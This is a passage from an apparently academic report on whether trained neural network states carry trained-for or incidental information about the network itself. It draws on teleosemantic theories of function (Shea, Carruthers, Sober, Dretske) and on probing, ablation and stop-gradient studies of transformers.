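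Barnden (2022), in *Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness*, makes a related proposal, identifying consciousness with a process that has a "time-spanning, internal reflexivity". Whether the counter's state strictly represents itself depends on what counts as one state. If the state is the whole run of the counter, part of it carries information about an earlier part, but if it is the activation at one step, it carries information about a different activation. The philosopher David Lewis similarly said that an explosion causes itself "only in a derivative sense", because its early part causes its later part. A recurrent state seems to represent itself only in a derivative sense too.

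### Shea on reward prediction errors

Some states correlate with another state and also have a function that depends on what the other state represents. Shea's example is the dopamine cells that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded in the midbrains of monkeys. The monkeys had learned that a cue, such as a sound or a flash, came about a second before a squirt of juice. When the juice came without the cue, the cells fired more. When the cue came first, they responded to the cue but not to the juice. When the cue came but the juice did not, their firing dropped when the juice was due. The cells therefore seemed to signal the difference between the reward and the expected reward, which researchers call the reward prediction error.

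Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, set out a simplified form of the model that Shea uses. For each available action, the system stores an expected payoff *V*, and it chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often. After an action brings an actual payoff *r*, the system computes an error and revises its estimate:

δ = *r* − *V*

*V* ← *V* + α·δ

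Here α sets how far one result can move the estimate. If *V* is 4, *r* is 10 and α is 0.1, the error δ is 6 and the new estimate is 4.6. This δ differs from the δ of backpropagation, though the two play similar roles. The process that computes the error is the producer, and the process that revises *V* is the consumer.

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Shea argues that the error signal represents something about the *content* of another representation. A state passes his demanding test for this only if its correctness depends on what another representation represents. For example, a remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about a representation but not its content, while a remark that the price is higher than last week's is about the content.

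The error signal seems to pass this test. The reviser's function is to bring *V* closer to the average payoff. After a payoff of 10, it should raise *V* if the system expected 4 and lower *V* if the system expected 16, so the payoff alone doesn't determine the right revision. The revision helps when the signal matches the difference between the payoff received and the payoff that *V* represents, so on a consumer-based theory, the signal represents that difference.

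Shea adds that the signal has imperative content, which is to revise *V* by a proportionate amount. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses the term "pushmi-pullyu" for representations that both describe and direct. She introduces the contrast between describing and directing with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list, which the contents of the bag should match, or as an inventory, which should match the contents of the bag.

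Suppose the action's payoff is exactly 10 every time and the system's estimate, *V*, is still 4. The signal is +6, and the revision it leads to is right because the estimate was too low. A sceptic could suggest a simpler content for the signal that doesn't mention any representation, such as *this payoff was better than average*. But this doesn't explain why the signal helps. The payoff was average, so on the simpler reading the signal is false, even though it leads to the right revision.

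The argument assumes that *V* represents the expected payoff. If *V* were only a number that influences choices, the signal would carry information about another state of the system without being about what that state represents. One could also doubt that the signal describes anything, since its effect is to change *V*. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) lists error signals among the states to which neuroscientists ascribe contents other than descriptions of the world. Ward also asks what makes a state that shapes a system's behaviour a representation at all. Still, Shea's case is strong because it is clear what the consumer's task is and why the consumer succeeds at it.

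### Error signals in artificial learners

Computer scientists devised this kind of learning before anyone found its signals in the brain, so the argument extends easily to artificial learners. DQN, a network that plays Atari games, learns from the same kind of error. Pain and Mann count explicit design as one source of functions, alongside natural selection and reinforcement learning. DQN's programmers wrote the error into the learning rule to correct the network's own estimates, so the error has a self-directed function by design.

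The same reasoning applies to supervised learning. In the monitor, backpropagation started from the error *y* − *a*, which the update rule used to correct the output. If the output represents *a*, then on Shea's argument the error represents how inaccurate that representation was. Every network trained by gradient descent would then have a signal about its own inaccuracy.

But these signals belong to the training program, not to the network's activations. The program computes the error, uses it to change the weights and then discards it, and a frozen network no longer receives it. The learner as a whole, the network plus its optimiser, does have a state that represents part of the learner, but the programmers gave that state its function, not gradient descent.

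A better test is a network in which an error signal emerges from training. Suppose gradient descent trains a recurrent network on thousands of short games in which it chooses between two levers, with new payoffs in every game. Engineers then freeze the weights. To keep doing well in new games, the network has to learn within each game, by holding an estimate *V* in its activations and revising it after each payoff *r*. If one unit carries the difference *r* − *V* and drives the revision, and training built this connection because the unit tracked that difference, then Shea's argument applies to a state that nobody programmed.

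The network could also do without such a unit. The revision rule is equivalent to

*V* ← (1 − α)·*V* + α·*r*

which mixes the old estimate with the new payoff and never computes their difference. With *V* at 4, *r* at 10 and α at 0.1, it gives 3.6 + 1 = 4.6, as before. Good learning within a game is therefore no evidence of an error signal. A separate signal would be more useful if several parts of the network needed the same discrepancy, for example to revise the estimate and also to try the other lever after a surprise. Researchers would have to find the unit and show that the revision depends on it.

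Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, a theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives the errors in return. They say that in this theory the error is about the prediction, not the model that produced it. Their claim about brains is conditional because they don't think it is settled that brains work this way.

### Carruthers on dual content

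In Shea's case, one state has another as its target. Peter Carruthers, in *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, describes how a *single* state could represent both the world and itself. A visual state that represents red is available to several consumers. Some use it to plan actions, and another, a faculty for thinking about mental states, can use it to form thoughts such as *I am seeing red*. Carruthers argues that because the state is available to this faculty, it acquires a second content, *seeming* red or experienced red, in addition to red. In his view, this second content makes the state conscious.

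Carruthers uses the theory to explain why some vision is unconscious. Brain damage left a patient known as D.F. unable to recognise shapes. When asked to identify the orientation of a broad line, she did no better than chance, yet she was almost normal at posting a letter through a similarly shaped slot set at random angles. According to Carruthers, the visual states that guided her hand were available for controlling movement but not for higher-order thought, so they had only their first content.

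The theory depends on consumers, since the causes of the visual state don't change when it gains its second content. Carruthers accepts this and says that either teleosemantics or a functional-role theory would work. On functional-role theories, content depends on how a state interacts with other states, so the choice between the two matters here.

Carruthers counts it as an advantage of the dual-content view that an experience's two contents must match. An inner sense that scanned people's experiences should sometimes malfunction, so that an experience of red might seem orange to the person having it, but this never appears to happen. On the dual-content view, someone who sees an orange surface as red misrepresents the surface, but it is true that the surface seems red to them.

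This advantage is a difficulty for an etiological theory, because the second content is true whenever the state occurs. It therefore has the same problem as an activation that represents its own value. The thought that the faculty forms can be false, for example if someone thinks *I am seeing orange* while having an experience of red. So it seems more natural to give the self-directed function to the thought, just as training the monitor to report *m* gave *y*, not *m*, the function of informing about *m*. The perceptual state would then be the thought's target and would not represent itself. Carruthers could avoid this result by choosing functional role over history. However, according to Closer to Truth, by 2011 he was inclined to think that consciousness doesn't involve higher-order representation at all.

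### Consumers that are available but unused

On Carruthers's theory, the higher-order faculty only needs to be *able* to use a state. On an etiological theory, a state's function depends on what states of that type did in the past, so states don't get a function just by being available to a consumer that has never used them.

A particular occurrence of a state can have a function without being used. Most sperm cells never reach an egg, but they have the function of fertilising one because some of their predecessors did. Likewise, an experience of red that nobody reflects on could have a function that depends on reflection, as long as reflection on earlier experiences helps to explain why the faculty still has access to them.

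Suppose we add a gate *g* between the monitor and its output, so that *y* = *g*·*u*·*m*, where *g* is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. The gradient on the readout is (*y* − *a*)·*g*·*m*, which is zero whenever the gate is closed. If the gate never opens during training, gradient descent never changes the readout, even though the connection is in place and would work as soon as the gate opened. The consumer is available, but what *m* carries has had no part in shaping the readout.

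If the gate opens on some share *p* of the training examples, the readout gets a training signal on those examples. Without weight decay, even rare use is enough to build an accurate readout eventually. With a weight decay of λ = 0.1, plain gradient descent and *a* at 2, the product *u*·*v* settles at

1 − λ / (4*p*)

as long as this is positive. It is 0.975 if the gate is always open and 0.75 if the gate opens on a tenth of the examples. If the gate opens on 2.5% or fewer, both weights shrink to zero. In such a network, occasional use protects a connection only if it is frequent enough to outweigh the decay.

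Shea's account appears to imply the same about idle consumers. In a reply to reviewers, Shea describes a rat that sees food, computes a route from its location in a maze and reaches the food. The success reinforces the whole system of computation and behaviour that produced it. A consumer that took no part in the computation contributed nothing to that success, so the feedback gives no reason to think it has a function.

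Combining Carruthers's theory with an etiological one therefore has the odd consequence that Swampman could not be conscious, even though he would have the same eyes and the same faculty for thinking about experience as the person he duplicates. Both meet Carruthers's condition of availability, but only the person has a history of using the faculty, so only the person could have states with the second content needed for consciousness.

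## Telling trained-for self-information from incidental self-information

The distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who illustrated it with a child's toy. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels separated by layers with holes, which are larger in the upper layer. When a child puts in large yellow, medium blue and small red balls and shakes the toy, all the red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls and of small balls, because the balls at the bottom are both. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, since the balls got through the holes because of their size.

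Sober's test is to ask what would have happened if one property had occurred without the other. A large red ball would have stayed at the top, and a small green one would have fallen. The same test works for a polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Selection would have favoured a light coat that kept the bear warm, but not a heavy one that let the cold in.

A network state also has many properties, and training may have favoured self-information only incidentally, as the toy favours redness. To find out, we would have to know whether training would still have kept the state's connections if the state had not carried that information. Training would not have kept the two-weight monitor's connections, since its readout fades when the signal is shuffled.

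The test has a limit, which Artiga illustrates with colour. A ball can't be red without being coloured, so it makes no sense to ask what would have happened to a colourless red ball. Likewise, a unit that carries information about which label the classifier favours also carries information about whether that label names an animal. An engineer can ask whether training would have kept a unit that carried only the information about animals, but it makes no sense to ask whether training would have kept a unit that carried the information about labels without the information about animals.

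### By-products

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised biologists for breaking an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. Their title refers to St Mark's Basilica in Venice, whose domes rest on rounded arches. Wherever two of these arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Resting a dome on arches always produces these spaces, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders put them there to hold the mosaics.

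Self-information can arise in the same way. Suppose one unit in an image classifier adds up the activity of a whole layer, and later layers divide by this total so that bright and dim images give similar results. The total also tends to be low when few of the layer's features match the image, and the classifier often misclassifies such images. The unit's function is to even out brightness, and its information about the classifier's errors is a spandrel. A researcher who found that information with a probe could easily mistake it for self-monitoring.

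By-products can acquire uses, as the spandrels did. Biologists call a trait that has taken on a new use an exaptation. Feathers, a common example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly.

### Four grades of self-information

It helps to distinguish four grades of self-information, according to how much training had to do with it.

*Initial* self-information exists before training starts. For example, the final state of an untrained transformer already contains enough information, in principle, to recover everything the network computed before it.

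*By-product* self-information comes with processing that training kept for another reason, like the information about errors in the brightness unit.

*Recruited* self-information starts as initial or by-product self-information, and training then builds a connection that uses it. For example, training might make a later layer lower the classifier's confidence when the brightness unit's total is low, because low totals were associated with errors.

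Self-information is *rewarded* when the training target directly specifies it. The monitor is an example because its target is one of the network's own activations.

Initial and by-product self-information are incidental, while recruited and rewarded self-information are trained-for. The theories of function draw the line in different places:

| Account | When a state has the function of carrying self-information |
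|---|---|
| Selection with copying (Kingsbury) | Never through gradient descent, which copies nothing |
| Selection among rivals (Garson) | When it is recruited or rewarded, if its connections gained influence over those of rival states |
| Recruitment (Dretske) | When it is recruited or rewarded |
| Stabilisation by feedback (Shea) | When it is recruited or rewarded |
| Producer-based content (Neander) | When training also shaped the weights that produce the state, because of that information |
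| Deployment | At any grade, if the information contributes to what people design or use the system to do |

The deployment account cuts across the grades, since it depends on what people want from the system and not on training.

### What untrained units carry about their own past

Echo state networks, a type of recurrent network, show how much self-information a network can have without any training of the units that carry it. *Reservoir memory machines* (2020) gives the rule for their activity as

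**h**ₜ = tanh(**U**·**x**ₜ + **W**·**h**ₜ₋₁)

where **h**ₜ is the activity of all the units at step *t* and **x**ₜ is the input. Engineers fix the weights **U** and **W** at the start, often at random, and train only the weights that lead from the units to the output. They choose **W** so that traces of the past fade with time.

Herbert Jaeger proposed a measure of these traces, called memory capacity. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) defines it as

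MC = Σₖ cov²(*u*(*t*−*k*), *y*ₖ(*t*)) / (σ²(*u*) · σ²(*y*ₖ))

Here *u*(*t*−*k*) is the input from *k* steps ago, and *y*ₖ(*t*) is a linear readout's best estimate of it from the present activity. Each term is the share of the old input's variance that the readout recovers. Jaeger showed that a network of *N* units can't score above *N* if the inputs are independent. In *Periodic structure of memory function in spintronics reservoir with feedback current* (2020), an echo state network with five units scored about 2.2.

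Memory capacity concerns past inputs, but a similar calculation works for a unit's own past activity. If a single unit follows the rule *h*ₜ = 0.5·*h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ, with independent inputs of equal variance, its present activity recovers 75% of the variance of the present input, about 19% of the one before and about 5% of the one before that. Over the whole series, these shares add up to 1, Jaeger's limit for one unit. The present activity also recovers 25% of the variance of the unit's own previous activity and about 6% of its activity two steps back.

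This makes an untrained network a useful baseline. If a probe recovers 30% of the variance in a trained unit's previous activity, and 25% in a copy with random weights, we need training to explain only the other 5 points. But a high baseline doesn't show that the information has no function. When engineers train an echo state network's output to recall an earlier input, they use the units' memory without changing the weights that produce it. On Dretske's account, this training gives the units a function they lacked before. A producer-based theorist would deny this, because nothing shaped the units to carry the information.

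### What probes find that the task does not need

By-products seem to be common in trained networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied models that read two sentences and judge whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or neither. They trained some models on about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Then they probed both for the tense of new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. For one type of model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary pairs. Results were also close when they probed for whether the subject was singular or plural, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

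Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input, which the models had taken from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, in models trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Tense had presumably been useful in the earlier training, so it would be wrong to call all of this information incidental just because the later task didn't need it. But some of it was incidental, since in artificial tasks the models encoded properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task.

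More recent work combines probes with interventions. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of up to 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions in the activations that carried this information had no effect on accuracy on those versions. Attention heads fetch information from earlier positions in the text. When the researchers stopped a head from fetching the matching bracket, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random connection.

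Depth therefore looks like a by-product, but Sharma and colleagues also report evidence against this. Other interventions showed that the decoded directions help determine where the head attends. The network may well use them at a point the original ablation did not reach, so a harmless ablation is weak evidence that a state is unused.

Information that fails to perform its function is different from information that has no function. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials in which a language model chose the wrong one of several candidate answers. In one setting, a probe on the model's last layer still found the right answer in 73.9% of those trials, 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". However, the model sometimes answered such questions correctly, presumably by using the same kind of information. If so, the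 unused information is more like a stopped heart, which still has the function of pumping blood, than like the sound of a heartbeat, which has no function.

Better probes won't settle whether self-information was trained for or incidental. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual method by reconstructing a model's activations from a list of properties, which gives a better idea of how much each property shapes them. But a property could shape a state heavily and still be a by-product, as a coat's weight is a by-product of making it warm.

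### Changing the training

Sober's test concerns what would have happened in a different history. Researchers can apply it to networks by rerunning training with one thing changed, which biologists can seldom do with evolution. For each of five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the data, *Mode Dynamics* (2026) repeated a training run with certain directions removed from every gradient. A repeat with nothing removed reproduced every loss and every recorded set of weights exactly, so any difference in the other runs came from the removal. The runs ended at step 10,000, so, as the paper acknowledges, they can't show whether the altered models would eventually have recovered.

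A stop-gradient can distinguish a state that training shaped for a later use from one that later parts of the network merely use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested this on transformers, which process text one position at a time and can retrieve earlier states at later positions. Under their *pre-caching* hypothesis, the network computes some information at one position because it will be useful at later ones. Under their *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the network computes only what helps at the current position, then reuses what it can at later ones. In this report's terms, breadcrumbs are recruited by-products.

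"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which blocks the gradient from later predictions to earlier states. Later positions can still learn to read the earlier states, but their errors can't change how the network produces them. In an artificial task, the network usually had to repeat the current number *x*, but sometimes had to add up sin(10*x*) for the ten previous numbers. Computing each sine in advance therefore helped with later sums, but not with the current output. When the sum was required 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training only 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Probes found the sines in the ordinary model's states at positions where they would only be useful later, so it had those states because of their later use.

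The result for natural language was different. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't see earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the past. Most of the information that later positions used would have been present even if training hadn't shaped earlier states to help them, although Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching matters more in larger models. These states carry information about text, but an engineer could put the same gradient block between a state that carries information about the network itself and the parts of the network that read it.

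*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the gradient into three parts to find which of them build a particular feature. The *direct* part comes from the prediction at the feature's own position, the *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions that use the feature, and the *shared* part doesn't pass through the feature at all. The shared part matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so weights that compute a feature where it is useful will also compute it where it is useless.

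Rofin and colleagues applied this to a version of Othello-GPT. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but the model's activations carry information about them anyway. They repeated the training run and measured how far each part of the gradient pushed the network towards its final way of encoding each square. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the 95% confidence interval for the direct part ran from −4.69 to 2.74, so it may have contributed nothing. The interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part. Much of the information about these squares therefore seems to have come from weights that were useful elsewhere.

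Whether that makes it a by-product depends on how we sort states into types. If the encoding of a square at move 10 is the same type of state as its encoding at move 30, it has a function even when nothing uses it, just as sperm cells have a function though most never fertilize an egg. If they are different types, the unused one is a by-product. The etiological theory alone doesn't seem to settle which is right, and the same problem will arise for any self-directed state that a transformer computes at every position.

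### Matching objectives and shuffling signals

Another way to find out why a component forms is to remove the reward for what it does. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this for *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. They trained two language models, each with a billion weights, on the same text from the same starting weights. For one model, the loss ignored every position where such copying would have given the right answer, 31.7% of the text.

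After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated string of random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered model with only 13.3%. A third model, which ignored the same number of positions chosen at random, reached 93.5%. So the altered model copied poorly because its training didn't reward copying, not because it had less to learn from. Over the whole of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads became very good at finding earlier occurrences, compared with one in the altered model. This is good evidence of selection *for* copying.

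But the altered objective penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it, because the word that followed last time is never the right answer where the loss still counts. Six of the altered model's ten best matching heads lowered the probability of the word they should have copied. An experiment on self-information would ideally make the information useless without making it misleading, which shuffling does if the signal has a mean of zero.

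To run these tests on the classifier, an engineer could add a small side branch that receives the activity of an earlier layer and can adjust the final confidence. Several copies would start from the same weights and train on the same pictures in the same order. In one copy, the branch has no connection to the output. If a probe finds as much information about errors in that branch as in the intact one, the information can arise there without a readout. In another copy, the branch receives the earlier layer's activity from a different picture. If its connection to the output then fails to grow, the intact connection grew because of the information in the signal. A third copy has a stop-gradient between the earlier layer and the branch, and comparing it with the intact copy shows whether gradients from the branch also shaped that layer.

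The network could compensate for the missing branch by tracking its errors elsewhere, so the engineer would have to probe the whole network. Shuffling destroys information about both the picture and the network, so it can't show by itself which kind led training to strengthen the connection.

### Checkpoints and seeds

Researchers who can't afford to retrain a network can often compare checkpoints, copies of it saved during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) did so for the Pythia language models. Pythia-6.9B's hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects before the model's output did. In the smaller Pythia-1B, the paper also connected the hidden states from steps 256 and 512 to the readout from step 1,000. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, this lowered the loss by 1.50 and 0.15 nats, respectively. Early in training, the hidden states carried information that the readout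 had not yet learned to use.

We would expect that order of events if training recruits information already in the hidden states. It doesn't prove recruitment, though, because the hidden states had also been trained since the first step. The gradient may have built the information for some other prediction, or through a readout that was still inaccurate.

Repeating an experiment with different starting weights helps to separate what training tends to produce from accidents of those weights. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into a completely untrained one. The best score of any head at finding earlier occurrences rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that stood out were also among the best in the trained model. Some heads were therefore suited to this role before training. The model without a reward for copying had the same starting weights,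 which may explain some of the matching that remained in it.

If a self-directed state appears with one seed but not with others, the training method is less likely to favour such states in general. But the state may still have a function in the one network that has it, just as a mutation that spreads in one population still has a function there even if it never occurs in another.

### Present use and past use

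Interpretability researchers most often test a component by ablation, removing it from the finished network and measuring the damage. This shows what the component does now, but its etiological function depends on what it did during training. If an engineer connects a unit to an alarm after training, the unit has an effect that it didn't have during training. A component can also have helped during training but do nothing now.

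In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found both past and redundant contributions in small two-layer transformers. The network saw two pictures with arbitrary labels and had to give the right label for a third. Early in training, the first-layer heads helped directly with the answer. By the end, cutting their direct path to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Ablating that path in the finished network would therefore not reveal that it had once lowered the loss.

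In the second layer, several induction heads did the same job. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, except that removing the strongest lowered performance by about one point. The strongest head alone reached about 98%, and so did all the others together. Singh and colleagues warn that removing single components can lead researchers to dismiss parts that do perform a function.

To learn what the extra heads were for, they retrained the network from the same starting weights with just one of these heads active throughout. The network learned the task whichever head they left on, but more slowly, so the extra heads had sped up learning even though the finished network could do without most of them. They also held selected activations at chosen values while the rest of the network trained, a method they call clamping. When they supplied the ability to find the right earlier picture,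 the ability to copy its label grew smoothly instead of after a long plateau. This shows that the development of copying had depended on finding the picture, which no ablation of the finished network could reveal.

A component's role can even reverse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed fixed sets of attention heads through training and found that, in one model, a set that harmed performance early on became useful later. On an etiological theory, any later function these heads have comes from the period of training when their contribution helped and the gradient maintained it, not from the early period.

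### Is it only a matter of degree?

A sceptic might say that nearly every state in a large network makes some small difference to the loss, so there is no sharp line between trained-for and incidental self-information. John Matthewson raises the biological version of this worry. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, reports his argument that natural selection comes in degrees and function apparently does not, which makes it problematic to define one in terms of the other.

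In simple cases, the degree is easy to calculate. Suppose developers train an output to predict the sum of how doubtful a text's author is and how likely the model itself is to be wrong. A state *m* with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 feeds this output, and its covariance is 0.45 with the author's doubt and 0.05 with the model's error. The readout's strength settles at the sum of the two covariances, 0.5. It would have been 0.45 if the state had carried no information about the model's error, so self-information accounts for a tenth of the readout's strength.

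This state seems to be mainly for tracking the author's doubt. One could say that it also has, to a small degree, the function of tracking the model's error, or one could set a threshold below which a contribution doesn't count. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary and would leave some cases unclear, but this state would still differ from one whose readout would have been exactly the same without any self-information. A harder problem is that contributions often aren't additive. When an output depends on the product of two states, there is no single answer to how much of the result is due to each.

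### Is there any selection against idle states?

Large networks usually have far more weights than they need, so an idle state does them little harm, whereas a useless organ uses up an animal's food. Sharma and colleagues trained their bracket models without weight decay, so nothing shrank the connections that didn't affect the loss. If training hardly ever removes anything, it may seem odd to say that it selects what remains.

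This is a good reason not to infer a function from the mere presence of a state, but a weaker reason to deny that states have functions. Much of the human genome seems to do nothing and persists anyway, yet the working genes still have functions. What matters is whether the used connections depend on their effects, which they can do even if idle ones drift. Redundancy doesn't rule out a function either. Most people can live with one kidney, but both kidneys have the function of filtering blood.

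Spare capacity is more of a problem for Garson's account, because it lets rival states both keep strong connections to the output. Training records could show whether either state gained influence at the other's expense while those connections were growing.

Engineers could also resume training with weight decay and see which connections keep their strength. This takes much less compute than training from the beginning, but it shows only what maintains a connection from then on, not why it formed.

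## Whether the state represents the network or the task

Even when training kept a connection because of the information a state carries, that history may fit several accounts of what the state represents. Philosophers call this content indeterminacy, and the frog is again the standard example. The state that triggers a frog's tongue helped earlier frogs because it occurred when flies, food and small, dark, moving things were present. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) explains a successful catch in eight steps, from a dark speck crossing the frog's field of vision to the digestion of an insect. The speck, its image on the retina and the insect are all part of the explanation, so past success alone does not determine which of them the state represents.

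In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) follows Neander in saying that the frog tracks specks in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. This orders the candidate contents from "low" ones, close to whatever triggers the state, to "high" ones, close to whatever made the response beneficial.

### The relay problem

States that might be about their own network face a further difficulty. Suppose a network computes a monitor *m* from an activation *a*, and *a* tracks the animal in a picture, *s*. Each of the three is either +1 or −1, with +1 standing for a panda and −1 for a skunk. If *a* matches the animal on 90% of pictures, *m* matches *a* on 95%, and the mismatches are independent, then *m* matches the animal on

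0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

of pictures. It is a better guide to the network than to the animal. Information theory has a general result of this kind, the data-processing inequality: if *m* depends on the world only through *a*, it can't carry more information about the world than about *a*.

Every later layer carries information about earlier ones, even in a network trained only to name animals. If carrying such information were enough for representation, every deep network would represent itself. But training usually kept the later state because of the information it carries about the world, not about the network.

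The equation for the readout gives different results depending on whether the target is the animal or *a*. If the target is the animal, the readout of *m* settles at 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. It would settle there too if *m* matched the animal equally often by a route that bypassed *a*, but it would fade to zero if *m* kept matching *a* while *a* was no longer correlated with the animal. Information about *a* therefore matters only as a means of matching the animal. If the target is *a* itself, the readout settles at 0.90. It would stay there if the link between *a* and the animal were broken, but it would drop to about 0.58 if *m* matched the animal by the route that bypassed *a*.

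When a theory implies that a state represents the organism's own early processing, philosophers usually take this as a sign that the theory is wrong. Bergman calls it implausible that animals represent patterns of excitation in their own nervous systems. But that judgment can't settle whether a network trained to predict its own activations represents them. An adequate theory has to rule out that the panda state is about earlier layers while still allowing the monitor to be about *a*.

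### Difficult pictures or wrong answers

A state that seems to represent the network's reliability may instead represent the difficulty of the task, and this alternative is harder to rule out. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures, of which 50 are hard because they are cluttered or dim. It gets 20 hard pictures and 5 easy ones wrong. A difficulty monitor flags all the hard pictures. If we read a flag as a prediction that the label is wrong, and no flag as a prediction that it is right, its predictions are correct for 20 hard pictures and 45 easy ones, or 65 in all.

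A conflict monitor instead flags pictures for which two labels get nearly equal support inside the network. It flags 30 pictures, 20 that the network gets wrong and 10 that it gets right. The monitor is right about 85 pictures in total, because it also leaves 65 correct answers unflagged.

If only the difficulty signal were available, training would build a connection from it, even though a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 75 times. This is because training usually scores probabilities, and the network makes errors on 40% of hard pictures but only 10% of easy ones. An output that gives these two rates has an average log loss of about 0.50, compared with 0.56 for one that always gives the overall rate of 25%. The conflict signal lowers the loss to 0.37. The connection from the difficulty signal would look like self-monitoring, but that signal responds only to pictures.

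Training can favour the conflict signal only if the two signals differ on some inputs. Suppose all 30 conflict flags fall on hard pictures. The monitors then disagree about only 20 pictures, which are hard ones that the network gets right, and these account for the whole gap between 65 and 85.

Suppose one output receives both signals and a constant, and training fits it by least squares to a target of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With only the difficulty signal and the constant, the readout weight on difficulty settles at 0.3. With both signals, the weight is 0.67 on conflict and −0.1 on difficulty. Difficulty now counts slightly against an error because the hard pictures without conflict are all labelled correctly, while a tenth of the easy ones are labelled wrongly.

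If the engineer removes those 20 pictures from the training set, the two signals coincide on every example. Gradient descent from zero then gives each signal a readout of about 0.28. Nothing in the training history favours one signal over the other, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't change that.

### Changing whose errors count

An engineer can find out which signal a trained monitor uses by scoring it against a different network's errors. Suppose another classifier also gets 20 hard and 5 easy pictures wrong, but its hard errors are unrelated to the first network's conflict. The difficulty monitor is still right 65 times. The conflict monitor, which still reads the first network, catches about 12 errors instead of 20 and is right about 69 times instead of 85. Experiments that compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it use the same idea.

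The test could miss the drop because two networks with similar training may make mistakes on the same pictures. Like ablation, it also examines only the finished network, not its history.

The network's training history bears on whether the conflict monitor tracks the network's errors or only the class of pictures that this network gets wrong. Another sceptical view is that it tracks only the class. Once the weights are fixed, the class and the errors coincide, because the picture alone determines whether the network errs. But the weights were changing during training. The network may have missed most pandas early on and later only those behind bamboo, so a signal tied to one fixed class of pictures would have become less useful as the network improved. If the readout of conflict survived these changes, the network's error explains its survival better than any fixed class does.

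The sceptic can also propose a class that changes with time, such as pandas before step 10,000 and half-hidden pandas afterwards. Bergman considers a similar candidate for what the frog represents, an insect before some future date or a pellet after it. Bergman thinks teleosemanticists may rule out such candidates by insisting on natural resemblances, since many other philosophical questions already require distinguishing natural resemblances from unnatural ones. This seems fair, although it means the history doesn't fix the content by itself.

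### What the later layers needed

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga divides the indeterminacy problem in two. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns stages on the causal path to a state, such as the insect and the pattern of light it casts on the eye. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns properties found together at one stage, such as being an insect, being small and being nutritious.

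Consumer-based theories can deal with horizontal indeterminacy, where a theory doesn't settle which cause in a chain a state represents. Artiga proposes holding the state fixed and asking what else explains the consumer's success. For example, a dragonfly's motor system catches its prey because a mosquito is there. The light pattern matters only because it produces the state, so it explains nothing further once the state is held fixed.

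The same procedure solves the relay problem. In the network that names animals, if we hold *m* fixed, whether the answer "panda" lowers the loss depends on the animal and not on *a*, so the state represents the animal. In the monitor whose target is *a*, success depends on *a* whatever the animal is, so the state represents *a*.

Suppose a later layer responds to either monitor's flags by lowering the network's confidence. This helps only when the favoured label is wrong, whichever monitor raised the flag. A consumer-based theorist should therefore say that *both* monitors represent the network's error, and that 30 of the difficulty monitor's 50 flags are false.

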